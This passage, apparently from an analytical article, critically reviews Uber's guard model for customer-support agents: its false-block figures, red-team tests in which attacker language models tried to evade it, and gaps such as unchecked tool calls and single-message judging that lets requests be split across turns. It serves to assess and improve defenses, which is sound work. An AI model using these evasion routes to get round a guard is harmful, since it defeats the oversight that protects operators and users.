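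The first figure is plausible, because in the model comparison the chosen model approved 99% to 100% of legitimate requests in three sets meant to reflect one agent's real traffic. A false-block rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 10,000 false blocks per million legitimate requests. If 1% of all requests should have been blocked, about half of the guard's blocks would be mistakes.

To keep the guard fast, Uber's system rejects prompts of more than 4,096 tokens before the model processes them. These made up 2.1% of a sample of 23,738 production prompts, or about 500. Uber doesn't explain what happens to the customer's request in such cases or whether it counts them as false blocks. If the system blocks these requests and most are legitimate, they alone would push the false-block rate above 1%.

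The false-allow rate is harder to interpret because Uber doesn't say what it is a percentage of. If it is the share of forbidden requests that get through, the guard does better in production than on PAGE, where it missed 4.7%, and much better than on the set of attacks where it missed 15%. That is possible, since most real off-topic requests are probably easier to recognize than deliberate attacks. If it is the share of all traffic, it says very little about how well the guard works, because on a service where 1% of requests should be blocked, a guard that allowed everything would have a false-allow rate of 1%.

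An average may also hide unequal treatment. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) warns that guards of this type may wrongly reject some groups of users more often than others. A support agent's guard could work well for most customers but regularly block those who write in a less common language. Uber would need to break down its false blocks by group to detect this.

Uber tested the guard against attackers who knew how it worked. Six language models attacked it over several turns, with different amounts of information. Knowing which model the guard used gave them no advantage, but knowing the exact allowlist did. With the list, the most capable attacker failed more than 85% of the time. In all other cases, the guard detected at least 90% of attacks.

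These results probably overstate the protection. The attacking models refused to write between 17% and 71% of the first attacks, and a determined person would not refuse. Uber keeps the exact list private and considers it unlikely that an attacker would get it. However, a support agent's job is no secret, so an attacker could guess much of the list by using the service.

### Tool calls and long conversations

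The guard checks the customer's messages and the agent's final answer, but not the tool calls in between, so it can't prevent an action that hidden instructions cause. PAGE doesn't test such attacks. It uses four kinds of agent from AgentDojo but doesn't run any tools or plant instructions in the material the agents read.

*Solving the Identity Crisis for AI Agents* (Mathew, Borole and Huang, 2026) describes another Uber safeguard, a gateway between the company's agents and its internal systems. Each tool call reaches the gateway with a signed record of the user who started the task and every agent that passed it on. The gateway can then check whether that user and that agent may use the tool, and remove sensitive data. According to *It's 11 PM; do you know what your agents are up to?*, a separate system scans the behavior of employees' and customer-facing agents for malicious activity and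 blocks unsafe actions. Uber can therefore stop attacks at points other than the final reply. The results for Persona Guardrail don't measure how well these layers work together.

Like Google's Model Armor, the guard judges each message without the earlier conversation. This helps attackers who split a request across messages, and it may also cause trouble for honest customers. A reply such as "Yes, the second one" makes sense only after the agent's question and doesn't clearly match anything on an allowlist. PAGE can't show how often the guard blocks such replies, because its shortest message has five words. Uber plans to have the guard check the conversation and tool calls as well.

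Airbnb already deals with one risk of long conversations. When its guard blocks a message, the pipeline also deletes it from the conversation history so that the agent doesn't read and follow it on the next turn.

Uber's method also takes more work with each added agent, since every agent needs its own lists, tests and reviews. Le Fil IA's *Le framework de sécurité IA d'Uber encadre les agents autonomes* (2026) quotes an IT manager at the United Nations who raised this concern and asked what companies should do about agents they buy. A company can usually run a bought agent's messages through a guard, but it may not be able to add checks before the agent acts.
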